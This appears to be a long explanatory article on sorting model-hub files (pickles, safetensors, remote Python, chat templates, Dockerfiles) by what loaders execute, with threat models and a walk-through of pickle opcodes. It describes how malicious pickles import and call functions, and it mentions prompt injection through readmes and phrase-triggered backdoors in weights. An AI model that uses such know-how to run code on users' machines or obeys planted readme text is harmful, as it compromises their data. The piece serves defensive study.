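# Classifying model-hub artifacts by what they execute

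## What a model repository contains and what happens when it is loaded

A model hub is a website and programming interface for publishing and downloading machine-learning models, datasets and small applications. Each published collection of files is a repository with a version history. Some of the files are passive, such as arrays of numbers or notes for human readers, while others can run. Loading a model may import Python source code or rebuild saved Python objects. A file's extension is a poor guide to whether this will happen, because it also depends on the program that opens the file and how the user has configured that program. This is why it makes sense to classify artifacts (any files or images in a repository that some program will consume) by what they execute rather than by extension.

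### The hubs

Hugging Face runs the largest hub. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. Eight months earlier, a crawl for *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, had returned 2,669,509 public model repositories, so the hub has been gaining more than 2,000 a day. Hugging Face also hosts over a million datasets and about 1.44 million Spaces, which are applications that run on the platform, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's account of the company's summer report (华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*).

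According to the same account, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or roughly 45,000, receive 99.2% of downloads. Carefully reviewing those repositories would cover nearly all ordinary use, but it would do little to protect someone whom an attacker directs to an obscure one.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and aims to close the deal in the first half of 2027, but it still needs regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*.

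In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) selected, from 15 popular hubs, the five that let a repository's own code run during an ordinary loading call: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. ModelScope, which belongs to Alibaba, and OpenCSG are Chinese hubs that work much like Hugging Face. OpenMMLab is a family of computer-vision projects with its own loading library. PyTorch Hub is closer to an index, since the code for its models is on GitHub and the loading call imports `hubconf.py` from there. The study did not include the library of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. That library supplies models mostly in GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings, tokenizer data and usually a chat template into a single file.

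### The files and their uses

Anyone can see what a repository contains before downloading the model. *Learning From the Best* used three requests per repository to collect the metadata, the file list with sizes, and the readme. A language-model repository on Hugging Face typically holds some or all of the following.

| Usual file names | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors`, `pytorch_model.bin` or a `.gguf` file | The weights: the model's learned numbers, in named arrays called tensors | Filling in the layers of the model |
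| `model.safetensors.index.json` | A list that pairs each tensor with a file | Finding tensors when the weights span several files |
| `config.json` | The type of architecture, the number of layers, their sizes | Choosing and building the model |
| `generation_config.json` | Default settings for producing text | Controlling length and randomness of output |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | A vocabulary, splitting rules and settings | Turning text into numbered pieces (tokens) and back |
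| `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in the tokenizer settings | A small program, usually in the Jinja language | Turning a conversation into the one text that the model reads |
| `configuration_*.py`, `modeling_*.py`, `tokenization_*.py` | Python source code | Supplying an architecture or tokenizer that the loading library lacks |
| `README.md` | A description, with a block of metadata at the top | Informing people, and feeding the hub's search and labels |
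| `Dockerfile` (occasional in model repositories, common in Spaces) | Instructions for building a container image, a packaged file system with a program to start inside it | Running the model or application as a service |

No loader executes the readme, but it affects which program a person uses to load the model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a popular model that finds names in English text, whose documentation directs users to a loading function in the flair library. Anyone who follows that advice gets flair's loading behaviour, including whatever protections its maintainers have switched on or off.

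### One load call, step by step

Many people load language models through transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains. The user passes a repository name to a function called `from_pretrained`, or to `pipeline`, which wraps the same machinery. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate this with `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1`, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A single line of the user's code sets off roughly this sequence:

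1. The library resolves the name. It checks whether the string matches a folder on the user's own disk, and if there is none it queries the hub, where the name stands for an account and a repository. Unless the user asks for a particular version, the library takes the newest one on the branch called `main`. No file in the repository matters yet. The user's string and the hub's records settle what comes next.

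2. It downloads files into a cache, a folder on the user's machine that later loads will reuse. It does not fetch the whole repository. It requests files by name as it needs them, starting with `config.json`, so a stray script can sit in a repository for years without running on the machine of anyone who loads the model this way. Siddiq and colleagues restricted their analysis to Python that loading can reach for exactly this reason: old utilities and leftovers would have inflated the apparent risk.

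3. It reads the configuration. `config.json` is plain text in a standard data format, and the library parses it for the architecture's type and dimensions. The file may also contain an entry called `auto_map`, which points to Python classes in the repository. In the DeepSeek example, `configuration_deepseek.py` defines a configuration class of its own. If the user has set the trust flag (`trust_remote_code=True`), the library imports that file now, before it has touched any weights.

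4. It chooses a model class, meaning the Python code that defines the layers and the arithmetic between them. `config.json` governs this step too. The library has a built-in table from architecture types to its own classes, and for a familiar type it can simply use the matching one. For an unfamiliar type, `auto_map` has to point to a file such as `modeling_deepseek.py`, and the load stops unless the user permits the import. Importing is already execution: Python runs every top-level statement in a file as it imports it, whether or not anyone later uses the class inside.

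5. It loads the weights. The library builds an empty model from the class and the configuration, then looks for weight files under a short list of expected names. It prefers safetensors, which stores only tensors and a short description of them, and otherwise falls back to `pytorch_model.bin`, which is normally a pickle file. For a large model the index file determines which pieces to open. The names present in the repository therefore determine whether this step copies numbers or interprets a pickle, which is a small program.

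6. It loads the tokenizer, either in a separate call or as part of `pipeline`. `tokenizer_config.json` names the tokenizer class and can, like `config.json`, point to Python in the repository. `tokenizer.json` supplies the vocabulary. The chat template arrives at this stage as mere text. It runs later, when an application formats its first conversation.

In transformers, files with names like `modeling_*.py` run automatically only if the user has set the flag and a settings file points to them. Siddiq and colleagues leave out the second condition, so their description is slightly too broad. `config.json` contains no code, and `modeling_deepseek.py` alone doesn't show whether it will ever run, so classifying the repository requires reading both files and knowing the user's flag setting and the library version.

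Other programs load models in different steps. Software that reads GGUF gets most of what it needs from one file and has no Python modules to import. PyTorch Hub, by contrast, begins by importing code.

### Why code travels with weights

A program saves a model's weights to a file by serialisation, which converts objects in memory into bytes. Deserialisation rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Kellas and colleagues describe model sharing as an exchange between two programs: one engineer writes a saver, which trains and serialises a model, and another writes a loader, normally with the same library. The two programs must use the same format, and formats differ in how much they can express. A loader needs very few kinds of operation to read safetensors. Pickle, Python's own serialisation format, can represent almost any Python object, including unusual ones a researcher may need to save, because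 a pickle file contains instructions that import and call Python functions. An attacker can use these instructions to call functions of their choosing when the file is loaded.

Even with a safe weight format, loading a model also requires a description of its structure. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, which a settings file could describe completely. Siddiq and colleagues point out that current models often include custom parts, such as a new attention mechanism (the component that relates the words of a text to one another) or optimisations for particular hardware. They give the example of a researcher who develops a new positional encoding, the way a model represents word order. The weights are useless without the code that applies them, so if the researcher does not ship that code, every user has to reimplement it from the paper.

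This argument is sound when a model is released but weaker a few months later. Settings are enough if the loading library already contains the right class, and the maintainers of transformers regularly add architectures that began as code in someone's repository. Once an architecture is added, a user can update the library, leave the trust flag off and load the same weights without running the repository's Python. The user then runs code from a library release that its maintainers reviewed, instead of code from whoever controls the repository.

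Wherever the code comes from, it runs with the privileges of the process that loads it. Siddiq and colleagues describe these as the same privileges as any other local Python process, which is more exact than the "full system privileges" they mention elsewhere. On a laptop, the code usually runs under the user's own account and can reach their documents, saved passwords, access tokens and the network. On a company's training server, it may be able to reach cloud credentials and other people's data. In a container, it often runs as the container's administrator, and the damage it can do outside depends on how well the container isolates it. Python has no built-in barrier between a model's code and the rest of the program. Kellas and colleagues recount that researchers who examined malicious pickle files on Hugging Face found payloads that collected details of the machine, stole credentials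 or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer.

### Where an attacker can stand

Siddiq and colleagues assume an attacker who has an account on the hub and can upload models or alter existing repositories. They work through three scenarios.

An attack by a malicious uploader has the fewest prerequisites. The attacker copies a harmless model, adds hostile code and publishes the result as an improved or compatible version. The hard part is persuading anyone to load it. Kellas and colleagues mention the familiar technique of typosquatting, or registering a name that people will mistake for a well-known one.

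An attacker who steals a trusted account's password or access token avoids this difficulty, because they can upload a hostile version to a repository that people already use. The signs that careful users check (a known author, a verified badge, a high download count) then make the hostile version look trustworthy. Step 1 of the load call makes this worse, because it fetches the newest version unless the user names one. Fixing the load to an earlier, reviewed version protects against this, but not if the repository was hostile from the start.

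In the remaining scenario, the original repository stays clean. Many companies download through internal mirrors, and every user has a local cache. An attacker who can tamper with a mirror, a proxy or a cache folder can change the files after they leave the hub, so the hub's scanning cannot detect the change. A poisoned cache can also keep delivering the payload on later loads, even without a network connection.

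Siddiq and colleagues wrote these scenarios for custom Python code, so the victim in each must set a trust flag. An attacker in any of the same positions could use a pickle file instead, and `trust_remote_code` would give no protection because it does not control how the library reads weights. The researchers' threat model also includes people who mean no harm. An author with little security training may publish loading code that contains a password or an unsafe call to another package, which an attacker can exploit later.

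### Harmful behaviour in the weights

A model can be dangerous without executing anything when it loads. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Such a model may contain only safetensors and settings, in which case loading it does not harm the user's machine and a scanner will correctly find no code. The danger is in what the model will write for someone who wants, for example, to attack another person's computer. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed for gaining unauthorised access, and in October the company took down one that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking, while others with similar descriptions stayed up. Inspecting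 file formats cannot settle the dispute over these models, because it concerns their purpose.

An attacker can also manipulate a model or its training data so that the model misbehaves towards its user, for example by giving wrong answers when a certain phrase appears. Detecting this requires testing the model's behaviour or studying its weights. Converting the file to a safer format does not remove the manipulation, because conversion preserves the weights. The manipulation can also lead to code execution if an application runs commands that the model writes. Even then, the weights remain data. The application executes the commands, and its permissions limit the damage.

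## How to sort artifacts by what the loading software does with them

A single load call can copy numbers, interpret a pickle and import the publisher's Python code. These operations carry very different risks, so a classification by execution uses them to sort artifacts. An artifact's consumer is the program that handles it, and an action is what the consumer does with it. Six actions cover nearly everything that happens to files on a model hub.

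### The six actions

| Action | What enters | What the consumer does | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | Bytes in a fixed layout, such as settings or tensors | Checks the layout and copies the values | A choice of values; more only if the parser has a bug or later code acts on a value |
| Deserialise | Stored program objects | Rebuilds them, in some formats by calling functions that the file lists | With an unrestricted pickle loader, any function that the process can import |
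| Render | A template and some data | Evaluates the template's expressions, conditions and loops to produce text | Control of the text, which may be a model's prompt; code execution if the template engine has a hole |
| Import | Source code or a compiled library | Loads it into the consumer's own process and executes its top-level statements | Everything the process may do |
| Build | A build script or Dockerfile | Executes its commands to produce a program or image | Commands on the build machine, and influence over whatever it produces |
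| Run | A finished program or container image | Starts it as a process | Whatever the account or container permits |

Parsing and deserialising differ in what determines which functions get called. A program that reads safetensors calls the same few functions whatever the file contains, so it parses. A program that reads a pickle calls functions that the file lists, so it deserialises, and the danger depends on which ones the program allows. Rendering has its own row because a template is a program, though one that its engine should confine. Hugging Face's documentation shows chat templates with conditional branches and macros (reusable blocks, like functions), but a template normally can't open a file or start a process. Building and running often happen on different machines. A build server may hold the keys for publishing software, which can make it a better target than the laptop where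 the finished program later runs.

Text can also cause harm without any of the six. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, may read a repository's readme and follow a sentence in it as an instruction, even though the software around the model has only parsed the file. What the attacker gains depends on the agent's tools and on whether the model complies, which can vary between attempts. Ordinary prose has no grammar that separates instructions from description, so the software can't reject the attacker's instructions as it would a malformed settings file.

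*CBCL* (2026) proposes a language for communication between agents. It cites von Hippel and Miyazono's argument that AI security is fundamentally a problem of input languages, with tool use and the parsing of model output as key points of attack. The proposed language limits the complexity of what agents may send each other. That limit may suit cooperating programs, but a readme has to remain readable prose. The practical approach is to record "followed as an instruction" alongside the six actions, and to treat whatever the agent then opens, installs or runs as a further artifact with its own action.

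### One file, several consumers

Different programs can do different things with the same bytes, so an action should be recorded for an artifact and its consumer together, including the consumer's version, settings and any optional packages. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the saving formats that five machine-learning frameworks document, and it has two entries for PyTorch's pickle format. With `weights_only=False`, PyTorch will call whatever functions the pickle lists, while `weights_only=True` selects a restricted loader that admits tensors and simple values. PyTorch announced in *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, that the restricted loader would become the default, so the update changes the action for users who never set `weights_only`.

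People who call a loader do not always know which settings apply. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced how other people's programs load vulnerable models. Some calls explicitly switch off restricted loading. Others are hidden inside wrappers. For example, the constructor for YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, calls PyTorch's pickle-based loader internally. Many programs had conditions around the call, but these were for choosing a model or finding a cached copy, not for checking the model's identity.

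A setting can also fail to take effect. Keras, a deep-learning library, has an option called `safe_mode` that is meant to block Python code stored in a model's layers. Digregorio and colleagues found that for files in the older HDF5 format, Keras accepted the option but ignored it without warning. Version 3.11.3 fixed this. They found a similar problem in Skops, a library for storing scikit-learn models. Its function for writing model descriptions used a protected loader for ZIP archives but switched without warning to a pickle-based loader for any other file, whatever its extension. Since version 0.13.0, Skops makes this switch only if the user permits it.

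An artifact's category can also change as the loading software changes. When Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) studied Hugging Face in *Models Are Codes*, loading a dataset ran the script of the same name by default. Later releases of the datasets library dropped support for such scripts, so the same files are now harmless to anyone who has updated.

Loading software varies less in how it handles chat templates. The transformers library renders them with the Jinja library, and Hugging Face also publishes a JavaScript engine. docs.rs' *tpt-jinja-chat* describes a Rust engine that handles only a subset of the language, including variables, loops, conditions and a set of filters. A template that relies on features outside that subset, malicious or not, will not work there.

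### A formal definition

A reference is a field in one artifact that makes the loading software fetch or open another. For example, the `weight_map` field in a weight index, which Hugging Face's *Loading models* documents, points to more weight files, and the `auto_map` field in `config.json` points to Python code.

Let *R* be a repository at a fixed version, *L* a loader with its version and installed extras, and *s* its settings. Together, *L* and *s* determine the following:

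- *E*, the entry files, which the loader looks for by name without a reference from any other file
- ref(*a*), the artifacts that the loader opens because of references in artifact *a*
- act(*a*), the actions that the loader performs on *a*

The reachable set *X* is the smallest set that contains *E* and is closed under references, which means that whenever *a* is in *X*, everything in ref(*a*) is in *X* too. The repository's class is the union of the actions over that set:

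class(*R*, *L*, *s*) = ⋃ act(*a*), for all *a* in *X*

To compute *X*, start with the entry files, add everything they refer to, then everything the new files refer to, and stop when a round adds nothing. The definition needs the word "smallest" because the set of all files would usually meet the other conditions too. That set would include every leftover script, so almost any repository with a `.py` file would count as executing code.

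References can point outside *R*. For example, an `auto_map` field may refer to Python code in a different repository, so pinning the version of *R* does not necessarily pin the version of the code. *X* therefore has to include artifacts from anywhere the loader will fetch them.

The calculation stops being exact once the loader imports, builds, runs or deserialises something without restriction. The resulting code can open further files whose names it computes while running, and no general procedure can predict those files for every program. The union is then a minimum, and a cautious user should assume the code can do anything the process is permitted to do. This also simplifies a defender's job, which is mainly to find out whether any of these actions occurs. Until one does, the references are mostly plain fields that another program can read safely.

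### A worked example

Suppose a repository's architecture began as custom code and transformers now has a built-in class for it. `config.json` still contains an `auto_map` field, but transformers can load the model without it. The table shows what four consumers do with the repository's files.

| Artifact | Python loader, default settings | Same loader, trust flag on | C++ runtime, after conversion to GGUF | Hub's preview worker |
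|---|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Parse | Parse, and follow `auto_map` | Parse (as fields in the GGUF file) | Parse |
| `model.safetensors` | Parse | Parse | Parse (as tensors in the GGUF file) | Parse the header |
| `pytorch_model.bin` (pickle) | Not opened | Not opened | Not opened | Parse, to list its imports |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | Parse | Parse | Parse (as fields in the GGUF file) | Parse |
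| `chat_template.jinja` | Render, when a conversation starts | Render, when a conversation starts | Render, if the runtime has a template engine | Show as text |
| `modeling_example.py` | Not opened | Import | Not opened | Show as text |
| `Dockerfile` | Not opened | Not opened | Not opened | Show as text |
| **Class** | **parse, render** | **parse, render, import** | **parse, usually render** | **parse** |

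For the Python columns, Hugging Face's loading guide confirms the preference for safetensors and the need for the trust flag. Its template guide confirms that templates aren't rendered until `apply_chat_template` is called.

If the publisher deleted `model.safetensors`, the pickle's entry in both Python columns would change from "not opened" to "deserialise", which current versions do with a restricted loader, even though the pickle itself would be unchanged. The trust-flag column has only one "import" entry, but once that Python module is running, it can open the pickle with an unrestricted loader, so the other entries in the column are minimums.

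The C++ column assumes a runtime that reads only GGUF, such as llama.cpp. Such a runtime cannot use this repository until someone converts the model. The conversion is a separate load, usually by a Python program, and has its own class. The column's entries follow from what a GGUF file can hold, which does not include Python modules or Dockerfiles. Runtimes handle the template differently, and some recognise common templates and apply built-in formatting without rendering anything.

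The preview worker's column is the least certain because a hub can give its workers any job. It assumes a worker that collects metadata for the web page and lists the modules a pickle would import, as Digregorio and colleagues describe for Hugging Face's pickle scanning. A worker that converts files is at more risk. In older documentation, Hugging Face sent users to a Space that downloads a pickle, deserialises it to convert it, and proposes the safetensors copy to the repository's owner. Hugging Face wrote that if the pickle contained anything bad, "it's Huggingface hub that will get issues, not your own computer". None of the four consumers builds the Dockerfile, but if someone copied it into a Space, the hub would build an image from it and run it.

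### How researchers find the reachable code

Working out the reachable set by hand is feasible for one repository but not for thousands, so Siddiq and colleagues automated an approximation for Python files on five hubs. They selected repositories that were likely to contain custom code, based on the hub's `custom_code` tag or on file names such as `hubconf.py` and anything beginning with `modeling_`. For OpenMMLab, they took every repository. They treated the files with those names as entry points and used a tool called JARVIS to build a call graph, a map of the functions that each function can call, across all the files in a repository. They then followed the graph from the entry points and discarded everything they did not reach. This left 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files, or 52%.

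The true share could be above or below 52%. The researchers interpret their results as a lower bound because Python programs can choose a module's name while running, and a call graph built without running the program may miss the connection to that module. But the method can also overestimate the share, because it counts every `modeling_*.py` file as an entry point, including those that no settings file refers to. Starting from the `auto_map` fields would give a better estimate for repositories that transformers loads.

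Pickles need a different method because most of the code they call is in the library that saved them. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, therefore analyses the library's source. It collects the classes that the library's models use and, recursively, the types of their attributes, then adds the functions needed to restore such objects. This is again a closure, but over types instead of files, and it yields a list of callables that a benign model from that library should need.

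Another option is to observe an artifact while it loads, as *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) does. This captures names that the program computes at runtime, which addresses the main weakness of call graphs, but it misses any code that the particular run does not trigger.

### Why more expressive formats should be riskier

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, gives a theoretical reason to put pickle and safetensors in different classes. Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson introduced the approach at the Black Hat conference in 2005, and Patterson later developed it with Len Sassaman. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and the part of the program that reads them as a machine that recognises that language. Its central hypothesis is that vulnerabilities increase with the machine's computational power.

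Formal languages form a hierarchy. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise a regular language, such as dates written in one format. Context-free languages allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets in JSON, and require a stack to keep track of it. The recursively enumerable languages are at the top and can require a Turing machine, the theoretical model of a general-purpose computer.

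*Grammars for Free* (2022) recommends keeping input languages as low in the hierarchy as the job allows and matching the parser to them. If an input language is recursively enumerable, nobody can guarantee that its parser will halt on inputs outside the language, so the program has no reliable way to reject all bad input before acting on it. Safetensors comes close to the ideal because a loader can check the whole header before it builds any tensors. A pickle loader executes instructions as it reads them, so it may already have called several functions by the time it reaches a malformed one.

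LangSec researchers also worry about two programs that read the same bytes differently. *CBCL* recounts how Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman demonstrated attacks that exploit such differences in X.509, the certificate system behind secure websites. On a model hub, the two programs are typically the scanner and the loader. A scanner's result is only useful if both programs interpret the file the same way, which is easier to ensure for a simple format.

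Evidence from the hubs fits the hypothesis but is a poor test of it. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, which they call the most expressive format. They know of no real attacks through ONNX or TensorFlow's SavedModel, which describe a model as a graph of operations, although both formats permit operations that attackers could abuse. But pickle is also extremely common, and attackers would have reason to choose it for its popularity alone.

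### Where the hypothesis runs into trouble

A parser can be unsafe even when the language it reads is simple. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016) points out that length fields of bounded size form a finite and therefore regular language, which puts them at the bottom of the hierarchy. But a C or C++ parser that relies on a false length can read or write past the end of its memory, and attackers can sometimes exploit this to execute code. The paper's examples of parser bugs include one in a URL parser that let attackers recover credentials from a password manager and one in Word 2010's RTF parser. Zhao and colleagues rate NumPy's array files as secure against code injection but still warn about buffer overflows. "Parse" in the worked example therefore means that the risk is low, but how low depends on the quality of the parser.

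LangSec's remedy is to generate parsers from a grammar, so that the designers of one generator have to avoid mistakes instead of every programmer who writes a parser. According to the 2016 paper, context-free languages are the most expressive class with trustworthy generators, and earlier work suggests that they are not expressive enough for network messages. Weight formats are full of lengths and offsets, so they will probably present similar difficulties.

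Even if a format has a simple grammar, a file can cause code to run by referring to code stored elsewhere. A `.keras` archive describes the model's structure in JSON, which has a context-free grammar. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras would accept the name of an ordinary Python function in place of a layer's name, then import and call that function during loading. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a short list of trusted modules, but the researchers got around the limit by reusing functions from Keras itself, and the maintainers tightened the checks again. In Skops, which also uses JSON, the code that checked a file and the code that loaded it relied on different fields. Plain settings can also cause code to run. NIST's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* describes a flaw in which a field in `config.json` led transformers to execute code from another repository.

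Supporters of LangSec can reply that JSON was never the real input language in these cases. Keras treated some of the strings in the JSON as names of Python functions, so the machine that handled the input was as powerful as Python. Pickle supports this reply. Its own instructions include no loops or jumps, so alone they are weaker than many template languages. The danger comes from the Python functions they can call. But the reply makes the hypothesis harder to use, because a format's specification no longer shows how powerful the input language is. One has to examine what the loading software does with the strings it reads.

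### Other ways of sorting

Sorting by file extension instead works tolerably well for counting files that aren't deliberately misnamed, and Kellas and colleagues used extensions to survey formats on Hugging Face. But extensions are useless against an attacker, because the attacker chooses the file's name. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle under several names, the hub's pickle scanner flagged it under some extensions and reported "not a pickle" under others.

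Sorting by the actual format is an improvement. Zhao and colleagues classified 15 formats by their exposure to code injection. They rated pickle and four related formats insecure, four TensorFlow and Keras formats potentially insecure, and the remaining six, including GGUF, ONNX and safetensors, secure. These ratings are a reasonable first guess, but the secure group includes NumPy's array files, and NumPy will unpickle objects inside such a file if the caller sets `allow_pickle`. The secure rating for these files is therefore correct only when `allow_pickle` is off, a condition the rating leaves out.

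A library tag such as `keras` indicates which software will probably load an artifact, but users can choose another program, and the tag leaves out versions and settings. The comparison by Digregorio and colleagues has four entries for Keras, some of which restrict stored code while others allow it to execute by design.

A publisher's reputation provides evidence about its intentions that file analysis cannot. It is weaker evidence about who controls the repository today, since Zhao and colleagues describe attackers registering abandoned names that once belonged to respected organisations. Siddiq and colleagues note that a verified badge on Hugging Face confirms an organisation's identity but does not mean that anyone has audited its files. Reputable publishers also use formats that execute code. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted more than 500 pickle-only models from Meta, Google,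 Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel among the hub's frequently downloaded repositories.

Scan verdicts depend on what the scanner can recognise. *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* (2013) explains that engineers design intrusion detectors around a class of languages simple enough to analyse, but exploits may belong to a larger class. This mismatch produces both false alarms and missed attacks.

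Security taxonomies classify attacks and weaknesses rather than what files do when loaded. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, covers supply-chain compromise and tricking users into opening unsafe artifacts, but a user can't tell from those headings whether a given file will execute. OWASP, a software-security foundation, publishes lists of the most serious risks, and CWE is a catalogue of software weaknesses. Siddiq and colleagues reported findings under both. On Hugging Face, one analysis tool put 1,737 findings under the CWE heading for unsafe deserialisation but only 171 under OWASP's Insecure Deserialization, most likely because many of the tool's rules carry a CWE label and no OWASP one. Anyone who used the OWASP totals to judge how much deserialisation takes place would be badly misled.

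*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) separates symbolic artifacts, which people can compare line by line and audit, from trained ones such as weights, which they cannot. This distinction explains why a new version of a model is much harder to review than a new version of a program. It is less helpful for classifying artifacts by what they execute, since a pickle file can contain both trained numbers and a program.

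*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) rates an artifact by the authority it will have in use. A raw model may score 1 or 2 in an experiment, and the same model may score 3 when an organisation serves it in production or loads it with remote code. Actions alone do not capture this difference. Importing a stranger's module is the same action on an isolated test machine as on a server that holds customers' data, but it can do far more damage on the server.

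## Pickle files and the loaders that restrict them

Because a pickle file can import and call Python functions, loading a stranger's pickle without restrictions is about as risky as running a stranger's script. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns against ever loading a pickle that could have come from an untrusted source. People who download models do this routinely, because PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves them as pickles.

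A restricted loader still executes a pickle's instructions but blocks any function that is not on an allowlist. This works well for files that contain only weights, but much less well for files that contain whole Python objects, which is how several popular libraries publish their models.

### The pickle machine

Python executes a pickle on a small virtual machine, described most fully in the comments of Python's `pickletools` module. The machine keeps objects in two places, a stack and a memo. Instructions put objects on top of the stack or take them off. The memo is a numbered list of objects to be used again, for example because the same object appears twice in the pickled data.

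A pickle is a sequence of instructions called opcodes, each one byte long and sometimes followed by data such as a number or a string. The pickle machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches `STOP`, then returns the object on top of the stack.

Most pickle opcodes only build simple objects such as numbers, strings and lists. The opcodes that matter for security import, invoke or alter an object, and *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026), a study of pickle scanning, singles these out.

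| Opcodes | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL`, `STACK_GLOBAL` | A module name and an object name | Import the object and push it onto the stack |
| `EXT1`, `EXT2`, `EXT4` | A number | Look up the number in a registry on the loading machine and push the matching object |
| `REDUCE` | A callable (a function or class) and its arguments | Call it and push the result |
| `NEWOBJ`, `NEWOBJ_EX` | A class and arguments | Create an instance through the class's `__new__` method |
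| `INST`, `OBJ` | A class and arguments | Create an instance in an older way; `INST` also imports the class |
| `BUILD` | An object and its saved state | Call the object's `__setstate__` method or, if it has none, update its attributes |
| `APPEND`, `SETITEM` and similar | A container and new items | Add the items to the container |

Adding items to a container is usually harmless, but Qin and colleagues include it because the pickle may have imported the container rather than created it. In that case, the change affects the running program and not just the model.

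### A harmless pickle, step by step

The test cases in `pickletools` include the dictionary `{b'abc': 'def'}`. Pickling it on its own with protocol 1, an old version of the format, produces the program below. The table omits the steps that copy objects into the memo because no later step retrieves them. The top of the stack is on the right.

| Step | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
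|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `EMPTY_DICT` | Pushes an empty dictionary | `{}` |
| 2 | `GLOBAL '_codecs encode'` | Imports the function `encode` from the module `_codecs` | `{}`, `encode` |
| 3 | `MARK` | Pushes a marker | `{}`, `encode`, marker |
| 4 | `BINUNICODE 'abc'` | Pushes a string | `{}`, `encode`, marker, `'abc'` |
| 5 | `BINUNICODE 'latin1'` | Pushes a string | `{}`, `encode`, marker, `'abc'`, `'latin1'` |
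| 6 | `TUPLE` | Packs everything above the marker into one tuple | `{}`, `encode`, `('abc', 'latin1')` |
| 7 | `REDUCE` | Calls `encode('abc', 'latin1')` | `{}`, `b'abc'` |
| 8 | `BINUNICODE 'def'` | Pushes a string | `{}`, `b'abc'`, `'def'` |
| 9 | `SETITEM` | Adds the key and value to the dictionary | `{b'abc': 'def'}` |
| 10 | `STOP` | Takes the dictionary off the stack and returns it | empty |

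Steps 2 and 7 are dangerous because the machine imports whatever name the file contains, then calls whatever callable it finds on the stack. If the file named a function that runs shell commands, the same two steps would run a command. The Python documentation includes a pickle, shorter than the program above, that does this with a harmless command.

### Why importing and calling cannot simply go

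Pickle protocol 3, introduced with Python 3.0, has opcodes for bytes, so a pickle no longer has to import and call `encode` to rebuild a byte string. PyTorch still saves in protocol 2 by default, so its restricted loader has to permit `encode`.

The same solution does not work for every type, because the designers of pickle cannot know which classes people will write. Another test case in `pickletools` is a list that holds the same object twice. The object is an instance of a small class, with its `value` attribute set to 42. To rebuild the list, the program imports the object's class, Python's base class and a function that creates an empty instance. It calls the function, uses `BUILD` to set `value` to 42, and fetches the object from the memo for the second place in the list. The program needs an import to get the class and some kind of call to create the instance.

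A class can also use a `__reduce__` method to specify how to rebuild its instances. According to the Python documentation, the method normally returns a callable and a tuple of arguments. It can also return up to four optional items: the object's state, items to append, key-value pairs to store, and a function for setting the state. When a program saves an object, Python runs `__reduce__` and writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file. When another program loads the file, the `REDUCE` opcode calls that callable. The loading program never runs `__reduce__`, so it can't distinguish a callable returned by a class's own method from one an attacker wrote into the file by hand.

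A pickle file contains the name and module of any function it calls, but not the function's code. An attacker can therefore call only functions that the victim's machine can already import. This limit offers little protection, because Python's standard library includes functions that run commands or evaluate text as source code.

Before version 2.3, Python had a rudimentary allowlist for pickles. `REDUCE` would call a function only if someone had registered it as a safe constructor or it carried an attribute marking it as safe. The developers removed these checks, explaining in the comments that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee safety and that "there isn't a use case that warrants the expense". Sharing models has since become such a use case, and restricted loaders in effect restore the checks.

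### How model files wrap pickles

A PyTorch checkpoint, usually a file ending in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`, is normally a ZIP archive. It contains one pickle, `data.pkl`, and a separate file of raw bytes for each block of tensor data. The pickle refers to each block by a persistent ID, which is how pickle points to data outside its own stream. Loading the pickle then calls a PyTorch function that combines the block with a shape to make a tensor. Even a file that contains only weights therefore can't be loaded without importing and calling functions.

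Kellas and colleagues recorded the callables in models from 16 libraries. For 12 of the libraries, the models imported only three to five callables and invoked two. The other four libraries save much richer objects, and their models imported between 18 and 63 callables. In PyTorch, this is the difference between saving a state dictionary, which pairs names with tensors, and saving the entire model object, whose pickle names the class of every layer and anything else attached to it. An allowlist can be short if it only covers state dictionaries, but to load entire model objects it has to include the library's own classes.

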